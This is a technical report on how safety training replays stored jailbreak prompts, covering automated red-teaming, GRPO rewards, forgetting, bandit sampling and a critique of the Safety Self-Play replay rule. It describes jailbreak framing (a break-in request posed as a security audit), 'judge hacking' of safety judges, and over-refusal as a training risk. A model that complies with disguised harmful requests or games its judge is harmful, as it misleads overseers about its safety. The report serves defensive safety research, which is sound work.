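# Replaying stored jailbreaks in safety training: bandit sampling, regret guarantees and changing rewards

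## Red-teaming, reward-based safety training and bandit problems

Replaying stored jailbreaks is a way of training large language models to refuse harmful requests. Developers keep the prompts that once drew a harmful answer from a model and reuse them in later rounds of training. The store soon holds more prompts than one round can use, so developers need a way to choose among them. Some recent systems use methods from the bandit problem, a standard problem in statistics about making repeated choices with limited information.

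The stored prompts come from red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. People can do this by hand, and other models can do it automatically. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the automated version. An attacker writes a prompt, the model under test (the defender) answers it, and a judge, usually another model, decides how unsafe the answer is. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an unsafe answer from a defender trained to refuse, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that get one. The paper also separates the attacker's goal, such as guidance on laundering money, from the finished prompt that pursues it. A system can store either one for replay, and this report calls any such stored item a "case".

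Results depend heavily on the judge, and judges disagree. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter defender on the verdicts of one judge model. On 2,000 adversarial prompts from a public benchmark, that same judge classified 6.8% of the attacks as successful. Two judges not used in training each classified 25.7% as successful.

### How reward changes a model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities. The model answers a prompt, a judge or some other program scores the answer, and an update to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

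Yu and colleagues use a version called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. So do Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, a defence against prompt injection, which means slipping malicious instructions into the text that a model processes. For a single attack prompt the method runs as follows. The defender writes a group of answers, say four. The judge gives each safe answer a reward of 1 and each unsafe answer a reward of 0. Suppose three are safe. The average reward is then 0.75 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.43. Each answer receives an "advantage":

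advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The three safe answers each get an advantage of +0.58, and the unsafe one gets −1.73. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, more strongly the further the advantage is from zero. Two mechanisms keep the steps small. One removes the benefit of moving an answer's probability far beyond its old value in a single update (Yu and colleagues set the limit at 20%), and the other penalises moving away from a reference copy of the model.

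GRPO learns from prompts on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If all four answers are safe, or all four are unsafe, every advantage is zero and the defender learns nothing from the prompt in that round.

A defender rewarded only for safe answers could get a perfect score by refusing every request, including harmless ones. To discourage this over-refusal, Yu and colleagues mix harmless prompts into training and subtract reward when the defender refuses them.

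An attacker can train the same way, with reward for unsafe answers instead of safe ones. Beutel and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to leave an attacker producing nearly the same successful attack over and over. A defender that trains only on fresh attacks is therefore exposed to a narrow range of the possible attacks at any moment, and that range shifts as the attacker changes.

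### Why defenders keep old failures

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights. Training on this week's attacks changes weights that last week's defences also depend on, and if the data doesn't include last week's attacks, nothing in training corrects the damage to those defences. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting.

Sood and colleagues measured forgetting by training defences on nine types of prompt injection, one after another. For each type, they compared the share of attacks a defence stopped just after training on that type with the share it stopped at the end of the sequence. The average change is called backward transfer, and a negative value means forgetting. Backward transfer was +0.028 for COPA, which replays old attacks, and negative for all three rival defences.

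Replay is not the only part of COPA that affects forgetting. When Sood and colleagues replaced GRPO with direct preference optimization, which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, backward transfer fell to −0.231 even though the system still replayed old attacks. They did not test COPA without replay. Their ablation compares two ways of choosing old attacks, so it does not show how much forgetting replay itself prevents.

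Yu and colleagues did switch it off. For each training run, they took 4,000 attacks stored around a given step and tested them on that run's final defender, after 300 steps.

| Attacks stored around | ASR on final defender, no replay | ASR on final defender, with replay |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| Step 200 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Step 300 | 12.8% | 8.1% |

The system stored each attack because it had succeeded, so even 24.5% is probably an improvement since the attack was stored. The table does not track any single attack that the defender learned to resist and then stopped resisting. Better evidence of forgetting is that, without replay, older attacks work more often (middle column), a trend that disappears with replay. Yu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and each run generated its own attacks, so the two columns do not test the same prompts. Even so, a threefold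 gap on the oldest attacks is hard to explain by luck alone.

*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason for storing failures. In its system, Safety Self-Play, one model plays both attacker and defender and trains again on cases where either role did badly.

### Replay before language models

Replay long predates jailbreaks, and *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) traces it to work by Lin in 1992. A program learning a video game by reinforcement learning produces a stream of transitions, each recording a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. The simplest programs learn from each transition once and then discard it. Consecutive transitions resemble one another, but many learning algorithms assume that samples are independent. The program can also learn only once from a rare but instructive event.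 Experience replay stores the transitions in a memory and samples from it at random.

DQN, the DeepMind program that reached human-level scores on many Atari games, made experience replay famous. In the version that Schaul and colleagues describe, DQN stored the last million transitions and used each about eight times. *Experience Replay with Random Reshuffling* (2025) explains that when such a memory is full, new items typically overwrite the oldest.

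Schaul and colleagues asked whether some memories deserve more use than others. Ideally a program would replay whatever it could learn most from in its current state. Nobody can observe that quantity, so they used a stand-in: the size of the program's last prediction error on the transition, meaning the gap between the value it had predicted and the value implied by what happened next. They turned these errors into priorities p and drew transition i with probability

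P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

where α sets how strongly priority counts. At α = 0 every transition is equally likely. The prioritised version of DQN beat the uniform one on 41 of 49 games.

The scheme had a weakness that also appears in safety training. Recomputing every error after every update would take too much computation, so the program updated a transition's error only when it replayed that transition. If it always picked the largest recorded error, a transition whose first recorded error was small might not be replayed for a very long time, even if it had since become useful. Drawing at random with the formula above reduces the problem, because every transition keeps some chance of being selected.

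*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) stores game levels, each generated by a computer from a number, instead of transitions. Replaying a level means playing it again from the start with the current program, so the actions and rewards are new each time. This is the closer precedent for jailbreak replay, in which the system keeps an old prompt and the defender writes new answers to it.

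Stored scores still age under this arrangement, since each describes the program as it was when it last played the level. Jiang and colleagues therefore mixed two ways of drawing a level:

P(level) = (1 − ρ) × P(by score) + ρ × P(by staleness)

The second term favours levels in proportion to how long they have gone unplayed, and ρ sets the balance between the two terms. The method improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of 16 test games. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) describes the level selector as a bandit.

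### The bandit problem

Bandit problems are named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A player repeatedly chooses among several machines, called arms, whose payoffs are different and unknown. Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence (2015), in *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit*, stress that this is hard because the player sees only the payoff of the chosen arm. Similarly, doctors in a clinical trial learn how a patient fares on the drug they gave, but never see how that patient would have fared on the other one.

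Suppose there are three stored attack prompts, A, B and C, and a defender whose weights stay fixed for now. On each turn, a program picks one prompt and tries it on the defender. The program receives a reward of 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, since the aim is to find prompts that still work. A works 60% of the time, B 50% and C 20%, but the program has to learn these rates by trying the prompts.

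Always picking the option with the best average so far is risky. Burtini and colleagues give the example of a gambler who tries two machines five times each and then plays the one with the higher average forever. If the worse machine happens to do better in those first tries, the gambler keeps losing by playing it. The gambler has to allow for the chance that an average based on few plays is wrong.

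The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, puts a number on that doubt. It adds a bonus to each arm's average and picks the arm with the highest total. In a common form,

index = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of turns so far, n is the number of times the program has tried this arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that after 100 turns the record looks like this:

| Prompt | Tries | Successes | Average | Bonus | Index |
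|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 33 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| B | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.36 | 1.56 |

The rule picks C, the worst-looking prompt, because five tries are too few to judge it. If C turns out to be good, the program has found a useful prompt. If C keeps working only a fifth of the time, its bonus shrinks with each try. By the fifteenth try its index has fallen to 0.99, and the rule then goes back to A.

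Regret measures what all this searching costs. In words, it is the reward that the program would have expected from playing the best arm throughout, minus the reward it could expect from the arms it actually played. With averages that never change, the sum over H turns is

regret = Σ (μ* − μₜ), for t = 1 to H

where μ* is the true average of the best arm and μₜ the true average of the arm played on turn t. In the example, each try of B gives up 0.1 and each try of C gives up 0.4. Over the 100 turns that makes 40 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.4 = 6, so the program expected six fewer successes than it would have had by playing A every time. A good rule makes regret grow more slowly than the number of turns, so that the average loss per turn shrinks towards zero. The program cannot work out its own regret, because it does not know the true averages. Researchers calculate it in simulations, or prove limits on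 it.

### What training does to the estimates

Burtini and colleagues point out that the usual bandit model assumes that payoffs do not change over time. The three-prompt example satisfied this assumption by freezing the defender. In safety training, the defender is trained on the prompts that are picked, so it changes and the payoffs can change too.

Suppose that training on A cuts its success rate from 60% to 10%. A's record is still 33 successes in 55 tries. At the new rate, the program would need 14 more tries to bring A's average down to B's 0.50, and it would spend them on a prompt that the defender now mostly refuses. The bonus is also misleading, because it is smallest for A, which has the longest record but now the least accurate average. The success rates of B and C may have changed too, since the same weights produce the answers to all three prompts, and the program has no new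 results for either.

Designers of replay systems know that an attack's score becomes outdated as the defender changes. Sood and colleagues recompute the score of every stored attack before they start on a new attack type, and Yu and colleagues reduce the weight of old results every round. Both methods help update the estimates to match the current defender, but the defender still changes with the next update.

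A bandit rule needs estimates that stay accurate long enough to be used, but safety training is meant to lower the success rates being estimated. If A still worked 60% of the time after many rounds of replay, the training would have failed. It is therefore an open question whether a rule designed for fixed payoffs still chooses well when its own choices lower those payoffs, and whether any limit on its regret has the same meaning as it does for slot machines.

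## How failed cases are stored, chosen for replay and removed

In Safety Self-Play, a version of UCB picks which old failures a model trains on next. To avoid relying on outdated scores, the system replaces a case's old reward with a newly measured one each time it replays the case. Wang and colleagues give enough formulas and settings to work out by hand which cases are replayed and how often. With those settings, the rule mostly rotates through the cases, favoring hard ones only slightly.

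### From a judged answer to a stored case

Each training step starts with a harmful goal from a set of 5,000. The model first acts as attacker, planning a strategy and writing one attack prompt. It then acts as defender and answers that prompt. In one example from the paper, the goal is to learn how to break into a secure facility. The attacker presents the request as part of a security audit, and the defender complies.

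A separate language model judges the answer. It works from a list of prohibited uses and gives a whole-number score from 1, the safest, to 5. The scoring follows *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 served as judge. Safety Self-Play turns the score into two rewards:

attack reward = (score − 1) / 4

defence reward = (5 − score) / 4

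The two rewards for an answer always add up to 1, so a higher reward for one role means a lower reward for the other. If the attack reward is below 0.5, the attacker has failed, and the system stores the goal in an attack pool. If the defence reward is below 0.5, the defender has failed, and the system stores the attack prompt in a defence pool.

| Score | What the answer does | Attack reward | Defence reward | What the system stores |
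|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines, or steers towards something safe | 0 | 1 | The goal |
| 2 | Warns, or stays general and theoretical | 0.25 | 0.75 | The goal |
| 3 | Engages without due caution, but only partly serves the request | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing |
| 4 | Includes prohibited content, but does not directly fulfil the request | 0.75 | 0.25 | The attack prompt |
| 5 | Fulfils the request completely | 1 | 0 | The attack prompt |

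Every answer therefore adds one case to one pool, unless it scores exactly 3. The answer about the secure facility scored 5, so its attack prompt would go into the defence pool. The attacker's pool holds goals and the defence pool holds finished prompts, because those are what each role starts from when it tries again.

### What happens in a replay

Replay begins once each pool holds more than eight cases, which is the batch size. The system picks cases from each pool and runs them again with the model's current weights. If the case is an attack prompt, the defender writes a new answer and the judge scores it. If the case is a goal, the attacker writes a new prompt and the defender answers it.

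The old answer plays no part. Wang and colleagues write their training objective as if the pool held the goal, the prompt and the answer together, but their storage rule saves only a goal or a prompt, and their replay step recalculates the reward under the current model. (The system probably does keep the goal alongside each attack prompt. The judge scores an answer against the harmful intent, and an attack prompt may disguise that intent.)

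Some replay systems for language models reuse old answers. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) store a model's correct answers to logic, maths and programming problems, and later train the model to make them more likely. This works because the stored answers are worth imitating, which unsafe answers are not. After a few updates, an old unsafe answer may also no longer resemble anything the model would write. If the model generates a new answer when a prompt is replayed, it is scored on its current behaviour and learns from it.

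After each replay, the new reward replaces the stored one. If the new reward is 0.5 or more, the system removes the case from the pool. Suppose an attack prompt enters the defence pool with a score of 5, so its stored defence reward is 0. At the first replay the new answer scores 4, so the stored reward becomes 0.25 and the prompt stays. At the second replay the answer scores 5 again, and the reward returns to 0. At the third it scores 2, so the reward becomes 0.75 and the prompt leaves the pool. The system does not average these results, and it carries over only a count of replays from one replay to the next.

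A goal leaves the attack pool when the attacker finally gets an answer that scores 3 or more. The published algorithm has a small gap here because it stores failures only from fresh self-play, before the replay stage. If the attacker replays a goal and finds a prompt whose answer scores 5, the goal leaves the attack pool, but no step adds the new prompt to the defence pool. The defender may learn from that prompt in the current update and then not see it again.

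### How the index ranks cases

The system ranks the cases in each pool with an index:

index = (1 − r) + c × √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the stored reward, 1 − r is the case's hardness, and n is the number of times the system has replayed the case. The added 1 avoids dividing by zero when a case is new. Wang and colleagues set c to √2, which gives the same bonus as the common UCB formula apart from the added 1 and the meaning of N. They define N in two different ways. For now, N means the number of cases in the pool.

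For example, a defence pool might hold 80 prompts, about the size at which both pools level off in training. The system has replayed prompt X four times, most recently with a score of 5. It has never replayed prompt Y, which entered the pool with a score of 4.

X: 1 + √2 × √(ln 80 / 5) = 1 + 1.32 = 2.32

Y: 0.75 + √2 × √(ln 80 / 1) = 0.75 + 2.96 = 3.71

Y comes out well ahead, although the defender did worse on X. The same calculation for other counts gives the following:

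| Past replays | Bonus | Index if the latest score was 4 | Index if the latest score was 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.96 | 3.71 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 2.09 | 2.84 | 3.09 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 2.46 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 2.23 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 2.07 | 2.32 |

If the system always takes the prompt with the highest index, every prompt is replayed once before any is replayed twice, and twice before any is replayed a third time. In these first two rounds, hardness affects only the order, with score-5 prompts going first. After that, it also affects how often a prompt returns, as score-5 prompts get their third and fourth replays before score-4 prompts get their third (an index of 2.48 against 2.46). The gap grows over time, and by the time a prompt that keeps scoring 5 has had 34 replays, one that keeps scoring 4 has had about 15. But a prompt has to stay in the pool for a long time to be replayed that often.

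This happens because of the storage threshold. A prompt enters the defence pool only with a score of 4 or 5 and stays only while it keeps scoring 4 or 5, so its hardness is always 0.75 or 1. Goals in the attack pool have the same two possible values. Setting c = √2 is a usual choice when rewards range from 0 to 1, but rewards inside the pool differ by at most 0.25, while the bonus for a new case is nearly 3. With c = 0.1, a score-4 prompt that had never been replayed would have an index of 0.96, which is lower than that of any score-5 prompt in the pool, however often the score-5 prompt had been replayed.

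Wang and colleagues call the choice "sampling" but don't specify whether the system takes the case with the highest index, as UCB normally does, or draws cases at random with probability proportional to the index. Drawing at random this way would further weaken the preference for hard cases. A new prompt with a score of 5 would be only 7% more likely to be drawn than a new prompt with a score of 4.

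Taking turns is a reasonable way to use a small pool. If the system replays eight prompts from the defence pool at each step, it can replay 80 in ten steps, so no stored reward gets very old. The paper presents the rule as a way to concentrate on hard failures, but with these settings it does little of that early on. Most of the concentration comes from storage and eviction, which limit the pool to cases with a recent bad score.

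### What N counts

The paper defines N as the number of cases in the pool when explaining the index, but as "total replays" in the algorithm listing. The definition used affects how the algorithm treats a case that has not been replayed for a while.

If N counts total replays, a waiting case's bonus rises each time the system replays another case, slowly but without limit. Hardness never exceeds 1, so in a pool with no new arrivals every waiting case eventually ranks first. Standard UCB works the same way because its formula uses the number of turns so far.

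If N is the size of the pool, waiting does not raise a case's index. The system replays the case again only if the cases ranked above it drop below it, and some may never drop. Suppose the pool of 80 contains eight score-5 prompts that the defender never learns to refuse. Their indices stay above 1 however often the system replays them. A score-4 prompt has an index just under 1 after 140 replays (0.75 + 0.249). From then on, the eight score-5 prompts can fill every batch of eight, and the score-4 prompt never returns.

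Only a running count guarantees that neglected cases are replayed again. In practice the difference is probably small, because it would matter only for a prompt replayed 140 times without ever scoring 3 or less, and most early failures leave the pool well before training ends.

The arrival of new cases is a more realistic reason for older ones to be neglected, and neither definition of N prevents it. In the pool of 80, a new prompt has an index of at least 3.71, while one that has already been replayed has at most 3.09. Using total replays for N doesn't change the order, because the larger N also raises the new prompt's bonus. After 1,000 replays, the new prompt would have at least 4.47 and the old one at most 3.63. If enough new failures arrived at every step to fill the batch, older ones would not be replayed until the arrivals slowed.

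Wang and colleagues published the paper in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026, with the same title, authors and abstract as the January preprint. The abstract describes the replay rule only in general terms. It does not clarify what N means, and it contains no mention of a change to the algorithm or a regret theorem.

### One result, many replays

In an ordinary bandit problem, the bonus shrinks because each new result makes the average more reliable. Safety Self-Play also shrinks the bonus but doesn't average the results. After 24 replays, a prompt's bonus is 0.59, a fifth of its starting value, yet its hardness still depends on one answer and one verdict from the judge. The bonus therefore reflects only how many times the case has been replayed, not how uncertain the hardness estimate is.

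Overwriting the stored value tracks changes in the model faster than averaging does. In the earlier three-prompt example, a rule that averaged all its old results needed 14 more tries to catch up after prompt A's success rate fell. With overwriting, the stored value will usually fall at the next replay. But one unusual answer can move the estimate just as far, and a single lucky refusal is enough to remove a prompt. Generating several answers per replay and averaging them would reduce that risk without bringing back results from older versions of the model, but it would require more computation.

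Shen and colleagues chose something closer to this. They generate a group of answers whenever a problem comes up in ordinary training, and they store the share that were correct. They also handle turn-taking differently. The chance of replaying a problem is proportional to

(1 − latest success rate) × min(1, steps since last replay / H)

where H is the number of steps in one pass through the training data. Right after a replay the weight is zero, and it then recovers steadily over the next H steps. Suppose that H is 100 and that the model last solved a problem on two tries out of eight. Fifty steps after its last replay, the problem has a weight of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. After another fifty steps the weight is back to 0.75.

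In Safety Self-Play, the bonus depends on how many times a case has been replayed, not when. Two prompts with ten replays each get the same bonus, even if the system replayed the first in the previous step and the second a hundred steps ago. The second prompt's reward is far more likely to be out of date. If the bonus is meant to bring back cases whose rewards need checking, the time since the last replay is a better guide than the number of replays. Prioritized Level Replay used elapsed time for this purpose.

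### Scores of 3

A score of 3 gives the defender a reward of exactly 0.5. The system stores a prompt only when the reward is below 0.5 and removes it when the reward is 0.5 or above, so a 3 counts as a success for the defender during training. But when Wang and colleagues test the finished model, they count any score of 3 or more as a successful attack. A prompt can therefore leave the pool as "resolved" because of an answer that would count as a failure in the test.

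The attacker's threshold doesn't have this problem. A 3 also gives the attacker a reward of 0.5, which counts as a success for the attacker, and the test correctly treats it as one. The inconsistency arises because both roles use the same threshold, so both pass in a tie.

Researchers disagree about whether an answer that scores 3 is harmful. On the scale that Wang and colleagues follow, a 3 means that the answer engages with the request without proper caution but is not glaringly inappropriate. Qi and colleagues count only a 5 as harmful in their comparison of ways to detect harmful answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated judges, counts scores of 3 and above as harmful, though its human labels use a slightly different five-point scale on which a 3 means partial compliance. Wang and colleagues could defend either cutoff, but using one for training and another for testing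 makes the training target easier than the test.

The obvious fix is to raise the defence threshold to 0.75, so that the system stores prompts that score 3, 4 or 5 and evicts them only at 1 or 2. Hardness could also take a third value, 0.5, which would give the index slightly more information. However, training repeatedly against borderline answers might make the model refuse requests that it should answer. Wang and colleagues do not report how many answers scored exactly 3, so the effect of the mismatch is hard to judge. Their final attack success rates are low even with 3 counted as a failure, which suggests that the mismatch did not do much harm.

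### Errors by the judge

Storage, ranking and eviction all use the verdict of one judge, which may be unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes attacks on four open models that yielded 6,642 answers an automated judge had flagged as harmful. Human labellers rated only 1,437 of them as harmful. On a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, the accuracy of four other judges was often close to chance.

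These results probably exaggerate the problem for judges in general, because the researchers had people label only answers that one judge had already flagged. This leaves out the many plain refusals that are easy to classify. The researchers also didn't test the judge used in Safety Self-Play. But flagged answers determine what goes into a defence pool, since a prompt enters only when the judge flags the answer to it.

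If the judge wrongly flags a safe answer, the system stores the prompt unnecessarily and wastes some replays on it. It will usually find the mistake, because each replay produces a new answer and verdict. If the judge wrongly passes an unsafe answer, the system either never stores the prompt or removes it, and doesn't check it again.

Some false alarms may persist, though. The attacker's reward comes from the judge, so training can push the attacker towards prompts that get high scores for harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls this "judge hacking" and describes the same pressure in attacks that are refined using a judge's score. In Safety Self-Play, such a prompt would score 4 or 5 at every replay, so it would stay in the pool and look like one of the defender's hardest cases.

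### No retests after eviction

The system never checks a case again after evicting it. An evicted goal remains in the set of 5,000, so the system may draw it again in ordinary self-play and will return it to the pool if the attacker fails on it again. The system will test the defender on an evicted attack prompt again only if the attacker writes the same prompt again, though the attacker might produce something similar for the same goal.

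This matters because models often forget what they have learned, as Shen and colleagues found. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competition maths with ordinary reinforcement learning and measured its success rate on each test problem at intervals. At the end of training, its success rate on each problem was on average 17.5 percentage points below the best it had reached on that problem. Only 6.5% of the problems showed an improvement and no detectable decline along the way. Some of the gap could be noise, since the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. But replaying earlier correct answers cut the gap to 4.5 points under the same kind of measurement, so noise can't explain most of it.

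Shen and colleagues studied maths problems, and refusing a jailbreak may be easier or harder to retain than solving an equation. Still, the cause they propose also applies to Safety Self-Play. As a model changes, the prompts it can learn from and the answers that training reinforces also change, which can undo older skills even when the set of problems stays the same. They also found substantial forgetting on problems in the training set, which are more like evicted cases than test problems are.

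*Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) describes a simple alternative to permanent eviction. When the model gets a maths problem right on every try, the scheduler moves the problem to a "solved" pool. Every ten steps, it retests the solved problem that has gone longest without a check. If the model still solves the problem every time, the problem stays in the pool and causes no update. If the model fails on some tries, the problem returns to normal training with a new priority. The scheduler also keeps a pool of problems that the model never solves, and retests three of them every ten steps in case they have become learnable.

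The retests take little compute. Fatemi trained on four problems per step and the scheduler rechecked one solved problem every ten steps, or one for every 40 used in training. A defence pool could likewise set evicted prompts aside instead of deleting them, and occasionally have the current defender answer one again. At the same rate, though, a run of 250 steps allows only about 25 checks, and a system that evicts hundreds of prompts would need more. Fatemi's small proof-of-concept experiment compared the whole scheduler with uniform sampling but did not test the scheduler without retests, so it is unclear how many forgotten problems they caught.

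## What the replay rule should seek: hard cases or useful ones

The replay rule in Safety Self-Play favours hard cases, meaning those on which the defender currently does badly. But a case's hardness doesn't measure how much the defender would gain from training on it again. Other samplers prioritise cases by how widely rewards vary across repeated answers, by recent progress or by estimated improvement, or they favour the group of cases on which the model does worst. Bandits that search for new attacks usually optimise for attack success.

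### A case that the judge always gets wrong

Suppose a defence pool holds two prompts. One asks for a scene from a thriller about a poisoner. The defender writes a scene with no usable instructions, but the judge gives every version a 5 because of the subject. The other prompt is a real jailbreak, which the defender gradually learns to refuse. Each replay lowers its hardness, averaged over several answers, by 0.1.

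Both prompts start with a hardness of 1. A sampler that always takes the hardest case might replay the jailbreak once, which lowers its hardness to 0.9. The thriller prompt is still at 1, so it gets every later replay. Four more replays of the jailbreak would have lowered its hardness to 0.5, where Safety Self-Play counts a case as solved. A sampler that favored cases whose hardness had recently changed would have chosen the jailbreak, because the thriller prompt's hardness never changes.

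The bonus in Safety Self-Play prevents this extreme result by rotating through the prompts. But the thriller prompt never leaves the pool. If 8 of 80 stored prompts are like it, they make up 10% of the pool. Once the defender has solved 60 of the others, those 8 make up 40%, unless new failures enter the pool.

Research on image classifiers suggests that this is a common problem. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt* (Mindermann, Brauner et al., 2022) found that methods which pick the examples with the highest loss (the model's error on an example) mostly pick mislabelled ones. In the 2021 workshop version, when just 10% of the training data had random labels, training on the highest-loss examples worked much worse than training on randomly chosen ones. *When does loss-based prioritization fail?* (Hu, Hu et al., 2021) also found that such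 methods do worse on noisy and corrupted data.

Mindermann and colleagues propose a different quantity:

reducible loss = current model's loss − loss of a second model trained on separate data

If the second model also does badly on an example, the label is probably wrong or the example is too unusual to learn from other data. On a million clothing photos from the web, the method needed 18 times fewer training steps than random selection and reached 2% higher accuracy.

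A defender could borrow this idea by taking each prompt's hardness for the model being trained and subtracting its hardness for a second, separately trained model. The thriller prompt would have a hardness of 1 for both models, so its score would be zero. However, the method gives low priority to unusual examples, on the assumption that they will rarely come up in testing. That assumption is unsafe for jailbreaks, because attackers look for unusual prompts that work.

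### When every answer scores alike

GRPO gets no signal from a prompt when all the answers receive the same reward, which is most likely for very hard and very easy prompts. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, gives the probability as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

where p is the chance that one answer succeeds and G is the number of answers. For a defender, success means a safe answer. With eight answers and a 5% chance of success, the probability that all eight fail is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The probability that all eight succeed is negligible.

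| Chance of a safe answer | Hardness | Chance that all 8 answers score alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.99 | 92% |
| 5% | 0.95 | 66% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.8% |

Sampling by hardness favors the top rows, where GRPO is least likely to learn anything. The standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)), is largest at p = 50%, so sampling by spread favors the bottom row.

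Training can still change the model slightly when every attempt in a group earns the same reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training on 190 maths problems that a model had either always or never solved in 512 tries. The advantages vanished, leaving the penalty for moving away from the reference copy as the main influence. If a defender's reference copy is the model from before safety training, replaying jailbreaks that the defended model never resists could pull it slightly back towards its old behaviour.

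Koyluoglu compared the two kinds of sampler on competition maths. SPaCe is a scheduler that prioritises problems with low reward. 54% of its picks were problems that the untrained model had failed in all eight tries, and 54% of its groups of answers gave no signal. Koyluoglu's own sampler, which prioritises reward spread, cut the share of groups with no signal to 23% on the same clusters of problems. Accuracy after training was 40.65% with SPaCe and 41.01% with Koyluoglu's sampler, a difference well within the noise.

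The spread-seeking sampler did better when Koyluoglu grouped the problems into nine levels of difficulty, reaching 42.25% compared with 40.24% for uniform sampling. Groups with equal rewards waste computation, but across ten ways of dividing up the training batches, the share of these groups that the sampler removed had no correlation with the gain in accuracy.

The formula also assumes that each answer either passes or fails. Graded scores make ties less common. In a task where a judge gave partial credit for research reports, Koyluoglu found that only 1.1% of groups had the same reward for every answer. Safety Self-Play's five-point score could help too. Suppose 80% of a defender's answers to a prompt score 5 and the rest score 4. Pass-or-fail rewards would count all of these answers as failures, so GRPO would learn nothing from them. If the rewards were graded, a group of eight answers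 would all get the same score only 17% of the time.

The extra signal has a drawback because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the answers receive only two different scores, the advantages are the same size whether those scores are 4 and 5 or 1 and 5. Training can therefore push just as strongly towards a slightly less harmful answer as towards a refusal. If the judge mistakenly gives a 4 instead of a 5, the update amplifies that error too.

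### Progress and its measurement

Learning progress is the rate at which a model's performance on a task changes. Some samplers use its absolute value, so they also return to tasks the model is forgetting. As Koyluoglu notes, progress and reward spread often favour the same tasks. They differ when a model still fails at a task but has begun to learn it, because progress is visible before the spread becomes large.

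Progress on a single jailbreak is hard to measure. If the defender answers safely about half the time, a success rate based on eight answers has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of 25 points. A real improvement from 40% to 50% would usually be too small to distinguish from random variation, and a sampler might select prompts whose scores had changed by luck.

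Actor-Curator reduces this noise by comparing the model before and after an update on the same answers. In this system, described by Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, a small language model called the curator chooses training problems for a larger one, the actor. The actor writes eight answers to each chosen problem and trains on them. The system then checks how much more or less likely each of those answers has become. The utility of a problem is

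utility = w × average of (new probability / old probability × advantage)

where w is the problem's share of the evaluation set, and the advantage is an answer's reward minus the actor's average reward on that problem.

For example, suppose that the actor writes four answers to a problem and one is correct. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has −0.25. After training, the correct answer is 1.3 times as likely as before, and each wrong answer is 0.9 times as likely. Leaving out w, the utility is

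(1.3 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.9 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.075

This corresponds to a rise in the success rate from 25% to 32.5%. If all the answers had received the same reward, every advantage would have been zero, and the thriller prompt would have had zero utility, however hard it looked.

The curator observes utilities only for the problems it selects. Without a correction, a problem it selects often would accumulate more total utility than an equally useful one it selects rarely. Gu and colleagues therefore divide each observed utility by the probability of selecting the problem, and record zero when the problem isn't selected. Suppose two problems both have a utility of 0.075, and the curator selects one with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.02. Their corrected values are 0.375 and 3.75 when selected, but both average 0.075 per round. The drawback is that rarely selected problems produce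 large, noisy values.

In the basic version, the system multiplies each problem's selection probability by exp(η × corrected utility), where η sets the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A table of probabilities would be unwieldy for tens of thousands of problems, so the curator, which has 0.6 billion parameters, learns to score problems from their text. In each round, the system draws 2,048 candidates and the curator selects 256 of them. The utility correction accounts for both the draw and the selection. Gu and colleagues also prove a regret bound for an idealised version.

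The tests used puzzles and maths problems, where a program can check the answers, not jailbreaks. The actor had 3 billion parameters. The table gives each method's highest score in the first 100 training steps. SEC favours categories of problem with large advantages, and PCL favours problems that it predicts the model will solve about half the time.

| Test | Uniform | SEC | PCL | Actor-Curator |
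|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 44.74 | 58.87 | 57.24 | 62.12 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 35.12 | 36.00 | 34.12 | 37.62 |
| ARC-1D (pattern puzzles) | 26.74 | 27.87 | 26.37 | 36.37 |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 83.00 | 81.00 | 79.79 | 81.00 |
| AIME24 (maths exam) | 23.33 | 20.00 | 23.33 | 30.00 |

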